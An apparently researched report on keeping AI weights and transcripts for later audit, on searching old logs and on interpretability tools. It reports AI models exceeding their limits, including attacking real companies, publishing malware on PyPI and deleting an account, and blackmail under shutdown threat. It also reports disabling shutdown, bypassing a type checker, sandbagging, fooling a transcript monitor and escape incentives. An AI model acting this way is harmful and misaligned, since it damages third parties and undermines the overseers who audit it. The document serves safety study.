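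The order didn't affect customers with a zero-retention agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic offers similar agreements. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want these agreements, but they leave the developer with no transcripts for auditors to examine. If a model could tell which customers had such an agreement, it could exploit this by misbehaving with them. A monitor could read these conversations as they happen and save only a warning, but a later auditor couldn't check the warning against a transcript. Customers could keep their own logs and agree to show them to an investigator after a serious incident.

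Keeping the most important records conflicts much less with privacy. A model's best opportunities to sabotage safety research or copy its own weights would come inside the company that built it, where it writes code and runs experiments. Transcripts of that work contain some personal data about employees but no customer's secrets. The 1,300 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, for example, came from an internal test. A developer could keep all its internal transcripts for decades and still delete most customer chats on schedule.

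### A model that may be too dangerous to keep

Häggström objects to promises like Anthropic's because companies make them before they know what their models can do. He argues that tests before release are unreliable, since a capable model may hide its abilities, and people have kept discovering new abilities in models months after release. A company might therefore find out only after release that its model can design biological weapons, and would then have to shut it down immediately. Häggström half-jokingly recommends fitting data centres with petrol sprinklers for this purpose. He concludes that Anthropic shouldn't have made a promise it might have to break.

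But shutting a model down and deleting it are separate decisions. In the emergency, the company must stop every running copy and erase the weights from every machine connected to a network, but it need not destroy an encrypted copy on a disk in a vault. A reader replied to Häggström with a similar proposal, in which researchers would study the dangerous model in an air-gapped facility, with no connection to outside networks, and delete it on a fixed date.

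OpenAI locked away the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. This contained the danger and preserved the evidence, but it also prevented the investigators from accessing the model.

Offline storage makes theft harder, but an employee could still steal a disk. Suppose each copy has a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance of losing a single copy to theft within ten years is then 1 − 0.995^10, or about 5%. The chance of at least one theft rises to about 14% if one copy is kept for thirty years, or if three separate copies are kept for ten. Extra copies reduce the chance that a fault destroys the model, but they make theft more likely, so one or two copies may be the right number for a dangerous model.

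A fixed deletion date limits the total risk, but somebody has to choose it without knowing when better tools will arrive. The Venona analysts broke into the Soviet naval intelligence system fourteen years after its most readable messages were sent, so a ten-year limit would have destroyed those messages first. The danger can also change. Hacking skills that are exceptional in a model today may be ordinary in five years, and by then defenders will have fixed many of the weaknesses it could exploit. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen may stay dangerous for much longer. A review date would be better, because the custodians would have to compare the current danger with the current tools before deleting anything.

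Deletion is also hard to verify. A company can show that it still has a file by answering random requests for pieces of it, but no similar test can show that every copy is gone. Someone may have missed a backup or already stolen the weights. If the weights were stolen, deleting the official copy would prevent defenders from studying a model that an attacker still had.

Deletion is sometimes the right choice. If a model could help kill millions of people, and nobody can store it securely enough to keep out a determined government, even a small risk of theft could outweigh the value of anything an audit might reveal. Before deleting the model, the developer could run an agreed set of tests and save the results, along with activations from a wide range of harmless prompts. Auditors could no longer run new tests on the model, but they could still apply new tools to the saved activations.

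### Whether a stored model has less reason to deceive

Häggström also rejects the idea of keeping models to placate them. If a company has to adopt a policy because it fears how an AI would react to the alternative, he argues, it shouldn't have built that AI. This is a strong argument against building such a model, but it is less helpful to a company that has already built one or doesn't know whether it has.

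The 2024 proposal never to delete a misaligned AI starts from that position. It relies on the prospect of a later reward to persuade the model to admit its aims rather than try to escape.

A simple calculation shows what the reward has to achieve. Let a successful escape be worth 1 to the model and deletion be worth 0. The model's escape would succeed with probability p. If it cooperates, it believes people will reward it with probability q, and the reward is worth r. It should cooperate if:

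q × r > p

If an escape has a 10% chance of success and the model thinks people are 50% likely to keep their word, the reward has to be worth more than a fifth as much as a successful escape.

Whether this is practical depends on what the model wants. The proposal gives the example of an AI that cares only about the number in its reward counter. People could set that number as high as possible and leave one computer running, so r would be close to 1 at almost no cost. At the other extreme, a model might want to use as much of the universe as possible for its own purposes. Anything people could safely offer would be worth almost nothing to it, and it would try to escape whenever it had a reasonable chance. The argument therefore applies only to models whose wishes are easy to satisfy, and nobody knows how common those would be.

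Storage alone doesn't give a selfish model enough reason to cooperate. Suppose the model values storage at 0.3, because it hopes to be revived one day, and a successful escape at 1. If people store every model however it behaves, waiting quietly is worth 0.3. An escape attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, because the model ends up in storage even if it fails. Under this policy a selfish model would always do better by trying. Auditors have good reason to keep a model that tried to escape, since it may be their most informative one. They can do that without encouraging escapes if only cooperative models get an extra reward. Anthropic's promise covers released models however they behave, so it removes the threat of deletion without giving any model a reason to confess.

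The argument also holds only if a model would count a copy restored years later as its own survival. There is little evidence about what current models want. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that many models, especially older Claude models, express a strong aversion to retirement. In the statement that opens the essay, Claude Opus 4 is troubled by the thought of its conversations ending, which storing its weights wouldn't prevent. Newer models object much less. Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic, but the company also says that it tries to train models to regard retirement more positively, which could produce the same change. Either way, models wrote these statements when people asked them, and the statements may not show what a model would do to avoid deletion.

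A model also has to believe that people will honor the bargain. It can't check whether anybody will remember it in twenty years, and companies have so far promised very little. Anthropic records the preferences models express in retirement interviews but doesn't commit to acting on them. It did grant Opus 3's request for a newsletter, which was an easy way to start building a reputation. The proposal's author supports the policy despite such doubts because it costs so little, and that seems right for an ordinary model. For a model with dangerous capabilities, the policy also carries the risk of theft, and the incentive argument is too speculative to justify that risk on its own.

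### Giving another AI something to free

Keeping a model could also give it a reason to help another AI take over. A commenter on the proposal imagined a misaligned AI that builds a second AI, which takes over and then releases the original from storage. This plan works only if the original still exists. If CoCo-Q, the weaker model in Redwood's story, expected to be in storage when its successor CoCo-R took over, it would have a reason to help.

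This objection is strongest for a model that cares about its own survival, but the offer of a reward would also work best on such a model. The archive's effect on it depends on whose promise it trusts more. If it thinks people will probably stay in control and keep their word, the archive gives it a reason to want them in control, but if it expects another AI to win, the archive gives it a reason to help that AI. A model that cares only about changing the world would help a like-minded successor even if it expected to be deleted.

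An AI that could break into an offline facility guarded by people would probably have little need for an old model. The danger of theft is greater if the archive is easy to reach or if the stored model has a rare skill that the intruder lacks. An archive can reduce this danger by using a connection that carries data in but not out. No AI agent should administer the archive or hold its passwords, even if that would be convenient.

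### Comparing custodians

Nobody has yet built a public archive of this kind for the most capable models, so the comparison below is based mostly on each possible custodian's incentives.

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Already has the weights, the software and people who can run the model | Can delete or withhold evidence that would embarrass it |
| Government | Has secure sites and can require companies to hand over copies | May want the dangerous capabilities for itself, or keep the findings secret |
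| Independent escrow | Can outlast the developer and has no product to defend | Needs decades of funding and very good security |
| Several holders with split keys | No single holder can open the archive | Slow to open, and holders may disagree or disappear |

The developer is the natural custodian for ordinary models, since storing them elsewhere gives thieves another target. This arrangement becomes a problem when an audit might hurt the company. OpenAI decided which questions the Hugging Face investigators could examine and which details they could publish. A developer with sole custody could go further and falsely claim to have lost the archived files.

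Governments already guard more dangerous things than AI weights, and Venona shows that a government can preserve old records for decades. But Venona was also kept secret, and the American public didn't learn what the Soviet telegrams contained until 1995. An intelligence agency that held a model with exceptional hacking skills would be tempted to use it. If a government keeps such models, a body with no role in cyber operations should control access to them.

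Escrow is an established practice for ordinary software. A supplier deposits its source code with a neutral company, which releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or breaks the contract. An AI developer could deposit encrypted weights on similar terms, to be released to a named successor if it closes. The escrow company would also need the inference code and a test that the restored model works. Cloud companies might make practical escrow agents because they already serve some developers' models. Anthropic notes, for example, that Amazon's and Google's platforms set their own retirement dates for Claude. But cloud companies also compete with AI developers or invest in them, which makes them less independent.

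### Splitting the key

Splitting the key allows one organisation to store the encrypted file without being able to read it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is 1234 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 166, and adds it once for the first holder, twice for the second and three times for the third:

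- The developer gets 1234 + 166 = 1400.
- The regulator gets 1234 + 332 = 1566.
- The escrow company gets 1234 + 498 = 1732.

The developer and the escrow company can subtract their numbers to get 332, which is two steps of 166. Subtracting one step from the developer's 1400 gives the key, 1234. The developer can't work out the key alone because it doesn't know the step size. The real method does the arithmetic with remainders, which makes every possible key equally likely to someone who has only one share. A more complicated formula can require three of five holders to combine their shares.

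Suppose a key is split among five holders, and any three shares are enough to rebuild it. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its share to a thief, the chance that the thief gets at least three is about 0.12%. If each holder instead has an independent 5% chance of losing its share completely, the chance that too few remain to rebuild the key is also about 0.12%. The risks would be less independent for holders in the same country or with the same security software. Holders can also delete a model by destroying three of the five shares and any backups. Nobody can then recover the key, and every encrypted copy becomes useless.

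Once the holders combine their shares, the decrypted weights have to be in a computer's memory while auditors run the model. Auditors should therefore bring their tools to the archive and take away only results, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. At 100 MB a day, copying a 2 TB model over that connection would take about 55 years, or nearly 14 years if the model were compressed to 4 bits per weight. A short, dangerous answer from the model, such as instructions for a weapon, would still fit within the limit, so somebody also has to read what leaves.

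### Workable terms

Different records need different terms, because the danger of theft applies mainly to weights and the privacy problem mainly to customers' transcripts. A developer could adopt the following terms now:

- **Released models and those in significant internal use:** keep the weights indefinitely, with a named organisation to take over if the company closes.
- **Research prototypes, intermediate checkpoints and internal transcripts:** keep them for at least ten years, so that they last as long as the documents the EU code asks for.
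- **Customer transcripts:** delete them on the normal schedule, apart from conversations that monitors flag and a random sample with names removed, where the law and the contract allow it.
- **Models with dangerous capabilities:** keep one or two encrypted copies offline under split keys, and review the decision every two years. Delete a model only when most of the keyholders agree that the risk of theft outweighs what an audit could still find.

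## Searching old transcripts and working out what a finding means

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest break-ins dated from April. Anthropic found all three cases within two days, but it took almost seven weeks to publish a full account of why the models had done it, and its explanation changed in that time.

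### The July search

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then looked for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, when it found the first suspicious transcripts. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

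Anthropic tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had detected the break-in. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 60 days, it would probably have had no record of the April attacks.

Anthropic made this discovery by asking a new question with existing tools. Unlike Venona's telegrams, the transcripts were in plain text, which AI models could already read. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

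All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests for Anthropic, supplied the environment. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

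Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the runs. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, and when the model made no progress against the intended target, it found the real company online. It stole passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account. In all four runs, the model recognised that the company was real but continued.

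Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, the public site for Python packages. It had read that employees of its fictional target installed a certain package that didn't exist on PyPI, so it decided to upload a malicious one under that name. To do this it needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number, failed, and eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of these systems leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into the firm's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it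 then convinced itself again that the internet it could see was a simulation.

The remaining run involved an internal research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model searched for the target, ran long tests of whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems. Later it recognised that the company was real and stopped.

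### The incident that the first search missed

In August, while Anthropic was collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. One of them, from January 2026, contained a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The model tried to abort the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine, collected more passwords and read one person's private information.

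Anthropic had left these transcripts out of the search, so a more accurate detector wouldn't have found them. The company therefore repeated the search on about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious.

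The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says that almost no other developer could run a search this large. It also points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when the company knows about it, so a company that never searches its old transcripts will have less to report.

### Why most alarms are false

Serious incidents are so rare that most of even a good detector's alarms will be false. Suppose a detector catches every real case and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. In the July search, it would have flagged the six real cases and 1,410 of the other 141,000 runs, so only about 0.4% of its alarms would have been real.

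In general, if p is the proportion of runs that are bad, r is the proportion of bad runs that the detector catches, and f is the proportion of innocent runs that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is about 1 in 23,500. For half its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every real case could flag only about 1 innocent run in 23,500. At the 5% false alarm rate of METR's best monitors, it would raise 7,050 false alarms.

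Checking flagged transcripts takes a lot of work. The runs in the four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the longer ones contained about 2,000 actions. If a person needed half a day to judge each transcript, 1,416 would take 708 working days.

Long transcripts also produce more false alarms if the detector checks each action separately. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions. If a detector wrongly flagged one action in a thousand and its errors were independent, an innocent run of that length would have an 85% chance of at least one false alarm.

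### Searching in stages

Auditors can reduce the work by using a cheap filter first, then an AI model to read whatever the filter flags, and people to read what is left. This example uses the July figures with invented error rates:

| | Innocent runs left | Real cases left |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 141,000 | 6 |
| After a text filter that wrongly flags 5% | 7,050 | 6 |
| After an AI reader that wrongly flags 1% of those | about 70 | 6 |

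People would have to read about 76 transcripts, which would take 38 working days at the same pace. The AI reader would probably do worse in practice, because the innocent runs that get past the filter are the ones that look most suspicious.

Each stage can also miss real cases. If the filter and the AI reader each catch 90% of them, only 81% reach a person, so the auditors would probably miss one of the six. The filter should therefore flag anything remotely suspicious, since an extra false alarm at that stage adds only a little computing time.

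A misleading chain of thought can cause the AI reader to miss actions it should flag. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts after a run, on the original three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that nothing real was at stake. When the testers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. For the research model, removing the reasoning made the monitor worse. The monitor caught that incident only because the research model eventually wrote about the harm it had done. Auditors should therefore have the AI reader review each transcript once with the chain of thought and once without it, and follow up anything flagged in either review.

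Auditors can't easily show that a search has missed nothing. They could read a random sample of the transcripts that the filter rejected, but if they read 3,000 and find no problems, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 is bad. Anthropic's first scan rejected about 472 million transcripts, so those could still include more than 400,000 bad ones. A better test is to hide some known bad transcripts among the rest and count how many the search finds. The larger search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search.

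### Why motives are harder to find than internet access

A model that reaches the internet usually leaves specific traces, such as the address of a public website, that auditors can check against network logs. Auditors looking for a motive have nothing so specific to search for. Someone who reads only that a model uploaded malware can't tell whether it misunderstood its instructions, was too determined to win the exercise, or wanted to spread malware.

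Auditors can search for indirect signs, such as excuses for breaking a rule, but models also make excuses in runs where they do little harm. Anthropic used AI classifiers to search training records for episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then made an excuse for breaking it. The classifiers flagged roughly 2% to 4% of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. The most common excuse was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. At a rate of 2.5%, 141,006 runs would contain about 3,500 such cases. Even with a perfect detector, auditors would have to sort through thousands of genuine but mostly trivial cases, and they might still miss a model that broke rules without writing down its reasons.

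The accuracy of a search for motives is also hard to measure, because that requires knowing the true motive in each case. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests creating test cases with known answers. In one, a model's task is to repay a friend called Thompson, but it also has secret instructions to send money to an account spelled "thompsom". The researchers make an innocent version by taking a run in which a model simply repaid the friend and changing the spelling throughout the transcript. Both transcripts show a payment to the same account, but only the first model meant to divert money. A good method of investigation should detect that intent in the first case without wrongly finding it in the second.

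### How model forensics works

The same post and the research paper it accompanies use the term "model forensics" for investigating a model's reasons. Investigators begin by reading many transcripts and listing possible explanations. They then rerun the model with one condition changed to see what affects its behaviour. Finally, they find predictions that differ between the explanations and test them.

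The investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which sometimes bypassed a type checker instead of fixing the errors it found, shows how this works. The researchers considered three explanations:

- **Kimi was avoiding work.** If so, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix. It did.
- **Kimi misunderstood the task.** If it thought it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes say so when asked about the same situation in the third person. It never did.
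- **Kimi knew the developer would object and was prepared to hide what it had done.** If so, when Kimi could choose how thoroughly someone would review its work, it should ask for a narrow review more often after cheating. It didn't.

The researchers concluded that Kimi was lazy, but they found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They are less sure about the second finding, because Kimi might have suspected that the choice of review was a test, or not understood how a narrow review would help it. The post advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have good reason to think the experiment would have worked if the explanation were true.

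Changing only one condition is also difficult. An edit to the prompt can accidentally change something else, or leave traces of what the researchers meant to remove. Researchers can also miss two causes that are each sufficient on their own, because removing either one alone makes no difference.

This kind of work has often ruled out the most worrying explanations for a model's behaviour. Some models that were solving maths problems disabled a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped when researchers made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths. The findings are less clear for Claude Opus 4.1, which blackmailed people in 86% of runs of a test in which it faced deletion. When researchers removed an instruction to consider what the situation meant for its own goals, the rate fell to 18%, which is still high, although the instruction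 explains most of the blackmail.

### Testing Anthropic's first explanation

In July, Anthropic judged that its three incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the model during a test.) Anthropic argued that the models had believed their prompts and mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By the end of August, it blamed both poor security and two alignment problems. On 9 September, it withdrew its original explanation and admitted that it should not have used what Claude had written to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

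The operational explanation is partly right, because none of these incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed. The Next Web still sees them mainly as a problem with the companies that supply evaluations. But the configuration mistake explains how the models reached the internet, not what they did there. Anthropic also mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

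If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about whether the internet was real, better evidence that it was real should have stopped the model. Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to uploading the package, with such evidence added to its input. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned its plan for PyPI only when a line of output stated outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of reruns.

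The model could interpret the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed the results of its actions one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. Its earlier actions also seemed to make it more likely to continue. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but only 40% when given three turns earlier.

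Anthropic also gave other models the transcript up to the same point, to see whether any model would have done the same. Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time. Most other models did so 53% to 67% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always did. The comparison is rough because the other models were continuing a transcript they hadn't written, but it suggests that Mythos 5 itself was part of the cause.

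The distinction between a mistake and misalignment doesn't fit this case well. Mythos 5 apparently didn't set out to attack a real system, but it avoided drawing the obvious conclusion that it was attacking one. Its developers didn't intend this disposition and would reject it, so the model was misaligned in a broader sense. It showed no sign of a secret long-term aim, since it kept trying to win the exercise and didn't try to hide its actions. Anthropic also examined the model's activations, but considers that evidence weak.

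Opus 4.7's transcript looks the most damning, because the model knew that the company was real and attacked it anyway. The reruns suggest that it thought it had permission. Under the original conditions, it continued to engage with the company's site in about 69% of reruns. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was only reading. An instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. But the model had been careless about permission. It questioned whether it was authorised in only 1.5% of reruns, and when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that it had no permission.

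The research model had seemed the best behaved because it stopped by itself, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models. But when Anthropic reran it from the moment it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance were independent for each set of ten actions, the model would have had a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. If it depended more on some lasting state of the model, the attack could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. It couldn't have discovered this from the transcript alone, because the transcript showed only the one time that the model stopped.

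When Anthropic added an instruction that let the research model end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Its reckless behaviour therefore depended partly on having an impossible task and no way to quit. The early Opus 4.6 was in the same position.

These experiments have weaknesses. A rerun starts from a transcript in which the model may already have done something harmful, and the rerun model may continue that behavior to stay consistent. AI models invented many of the results that the rerun models saw, and other AI models graded the answers. Anthropic's staff could check only some of the grading, so they trust comparisons between conditions more than the exact percentages.

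Rerunning the exercise from the beginning brings a different problem, because the model may recognize that the rerun is simulated. Anthropic built a simulated version and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But every model that did so had written that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true this time.

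### What investigators need

An incident can have several causes, so the three types described in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) are more useful than asking whether it was an operational failure or an alignment failure. System-related causes include the data used to train the model, contextual causes include malicious instructions hidden in something the model reads, and cognitive causes include misunderstanding a request. Mythos 5's attack probably had causes of all three types: flaws in its training, a connection that was open, contrary to the prompt, and a biased reading of the evidence. The paper recommends that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request.

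After the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies track serious incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants each investigation to establish what the agent did and how its reasoning changed, whether it deceived people or worked with other agents, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants to know whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work.

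To answer these questions, investigators would need:

- the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened
- interviews with staff
- permission to run AI classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred in training
- for the most thorough investigations, the results of training a model without certain parts of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappears

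The Hugging Face investigators had transcripts but couldn't run the main model, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about its training. Anthropic had nearly everything on the list when it investigated its own models, but still didn't find a definite cause. It found training episodes in which Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its environment was a simulation, but these made up only about 0.025% of the total and became rarer as training went on.

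Anthropic came closest to finding a cause of the biased reasoning by comparing two versions of Mythos 5. It had developed some impossible training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that they could not be completed. It left these tasks out of the final version's training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy and because its employees preferred the version without them. It later compared the released model with a version that branched off from the same checkpoint midway through training and was trained on more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. It could not have made this comparison if it had kept only the final weights of Mythos 5.

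METR has also agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. Anthropic says the agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how quickly AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents.

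A full investigation can take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing a narrower one first to establish the basic facts. Anthropic's July report did this well. Apart from the incident it missed, its account of what the models did has largely held up. Anthropic also reached two of the three affected organisations within days of finding the attacks. Anthropic's mistake was to explain the models' motives before running the experiments that could test those explanations.

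## Examining old weights and activations with newer tools

Auditors can learn more from a stored model as tools improve, because they can fit new tools to the old weights. They load the model, run ordinary text through it and use the resulting activations to train or calibrate the tool. Then they replay a saved transcript and apply the tool at important points, such as where Mythos 5 decided to upload its malware.

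Venona's analysts could check a guess against other messages, but activations have no original text to recover. An auditor who interprets a set of activations as representing deception has to test that interpretation, usually by changing the activations and seeing whether the model behaves differently.

### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for one thing that the auditor has chosen in advance, such as dishonesty. The auditor runs the model on texts already labelled honest or dishonest and saves the activations from one layer. A standard statistical method then finds multipliers that separate the two groups. In a toy model with three activations per token, a, b and c, it might produce:

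score = 2a − b + 0.5c

If activations on the honest texts average (0.1, 0.9, 0.2), their average score is −0.6. If activations on the dishonest texts average (0.8, 0.3, 0.4), their average score is 1.5. The auditor might set the threshold at 0.5, then replay an old transcript and find a token with activations (0.6, 0.5, 0.2). That token scores 0.8, so the probe flags it.

A probe detects whatever separated the two groups of texts it was trained on, which may not be dishonesty. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried probes on models that some of the researchers had trained to underperform in tests. The probes correctly flagged one of these models on many different tests. But they also flagged harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, and the auditors didn't know how far to trust the results.

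### Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the auditor to choose a concept first. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few items from a very long list:

activations ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + f₃ × d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activations accurately while keeping nearly all the f values at zero. Auditors work out what a feature represents by reading the passages where it is strongest. For a replayed transcript, the autoencoder produces a list of active features at each token.

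The list of features from an autoencoder can help auditors decide what to ask. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained a model to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone mentioned specific legislation. An AI investigator that could only chat with the model found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. With an autoencoder, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers. For that model, the autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

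An autoencoder may also lack a feature for the behaviour auditors are looking for. The one in these tests was trained on Llama 3.3 70B before anyone had planted a behaviour in it. If auditors have the weights of the model they are investigating, they can train a new autoencoder on it.

Circuit tracing goes further by estimating how features affect one another. The auditor picks one output, replaces parts of the model with simpler components made of features, and draws a graph showing which features strengthened or weakened others as the model produced that output. A graph might show that a feature for "this is a test" led to a refusal. Each graph explains only one output and leaves out whatever the simpler components fail to reproduce.

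### Words the model is close to saying

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a new tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which turns activations into a ranked list of words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build it as follows:

1. Run the model on a thousand ordinary prompts.
2. For each layer, calculate how a tiny change to the activations would change the model's final layer, at that token and at every later one.
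3. Average the results into one matrix, J, for each layer.
4. To read an activation h, multiply it by J, rescale it, and apply W, the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into word scores.

word scores = W × rescale(J × h)

The highest-scoring words are those that this activation tends to make the model say, now or later. They often don't appear in the text. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fake one. The lens gave "panic" when the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before anything in the model's text suggested deception.

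The researchers also tested whether such words affect behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The lens gave words such as "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the activation patterns for words like "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Sonnet therefore behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The experiment altered the model's internals, so it doesn't show how often an unaltered Sonnet 4.5 would attempt blackmail in a real situation.

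The J-lens works only for single-token words and gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model might misbehave so automatically that nothing appears in the lens.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations in ordinary language. An auditor might feed it the activations from the moment Kimi bypassed the type checker and ask, "Does the model expect the user to object?"

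The oracle is usually a copy of the model under investigation with some extra training. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that the researchers put one set of activations per token into reserved places in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question. They train the oracle on examples with known answers. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that its oracles match or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks.

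*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles also invent answers and give vague ones. Its improved training made oracles more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. The paper also points out that activations contain a lot of information about the text, so an oracle may reconstruct the text and guess the answer from that. An auditor can test whether the oracle adds anything by checking if another language model answers just as well from the transcript alone.

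A concept missing from an oracle's answer is hard to notice. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that further training can make an oracle omit particular concepts that are present in the activations. An oracle that starts as a copy of a deceptive model might omit what the auditor is looking for.

### Comparing weights before and after training

If the developer kept a checkpoint from before a stage of training, auditors can subtract its weights from the later ones. The difference contains everything the model learned in that stage, but it has as many numbers as the model itself, so auditors need a way to interpret it.

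Researchers can run the same text through checkpoints from before and after extra training and compare the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent did this and identified the subject of the extra training much more accurately than agents that could only ask the model questions. Another method trains a small add-on, called an introspector, that makes a model answer questions such as "What task have you been finetuned on?" Researchers train one introspector on many models whose extra training they know, then attach it to a model whose training they don't know.

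In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained introspectors on 4,660 small models. Each small model had learned to act like a fan of some topic, such as Star Wars, but only when the prompt began with a secret phrase. The introspectors described 100 unfamiliar models almost perfectly. They did less well on harder cases, because an introspector can memorise the models it trains on. Boëlle and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the weights of pairs of models to create new training examples. With these examples, the introspector described 4.7 percentage points more of the hidden behaviours in the AuditBench models, which had been trained to conceal them.

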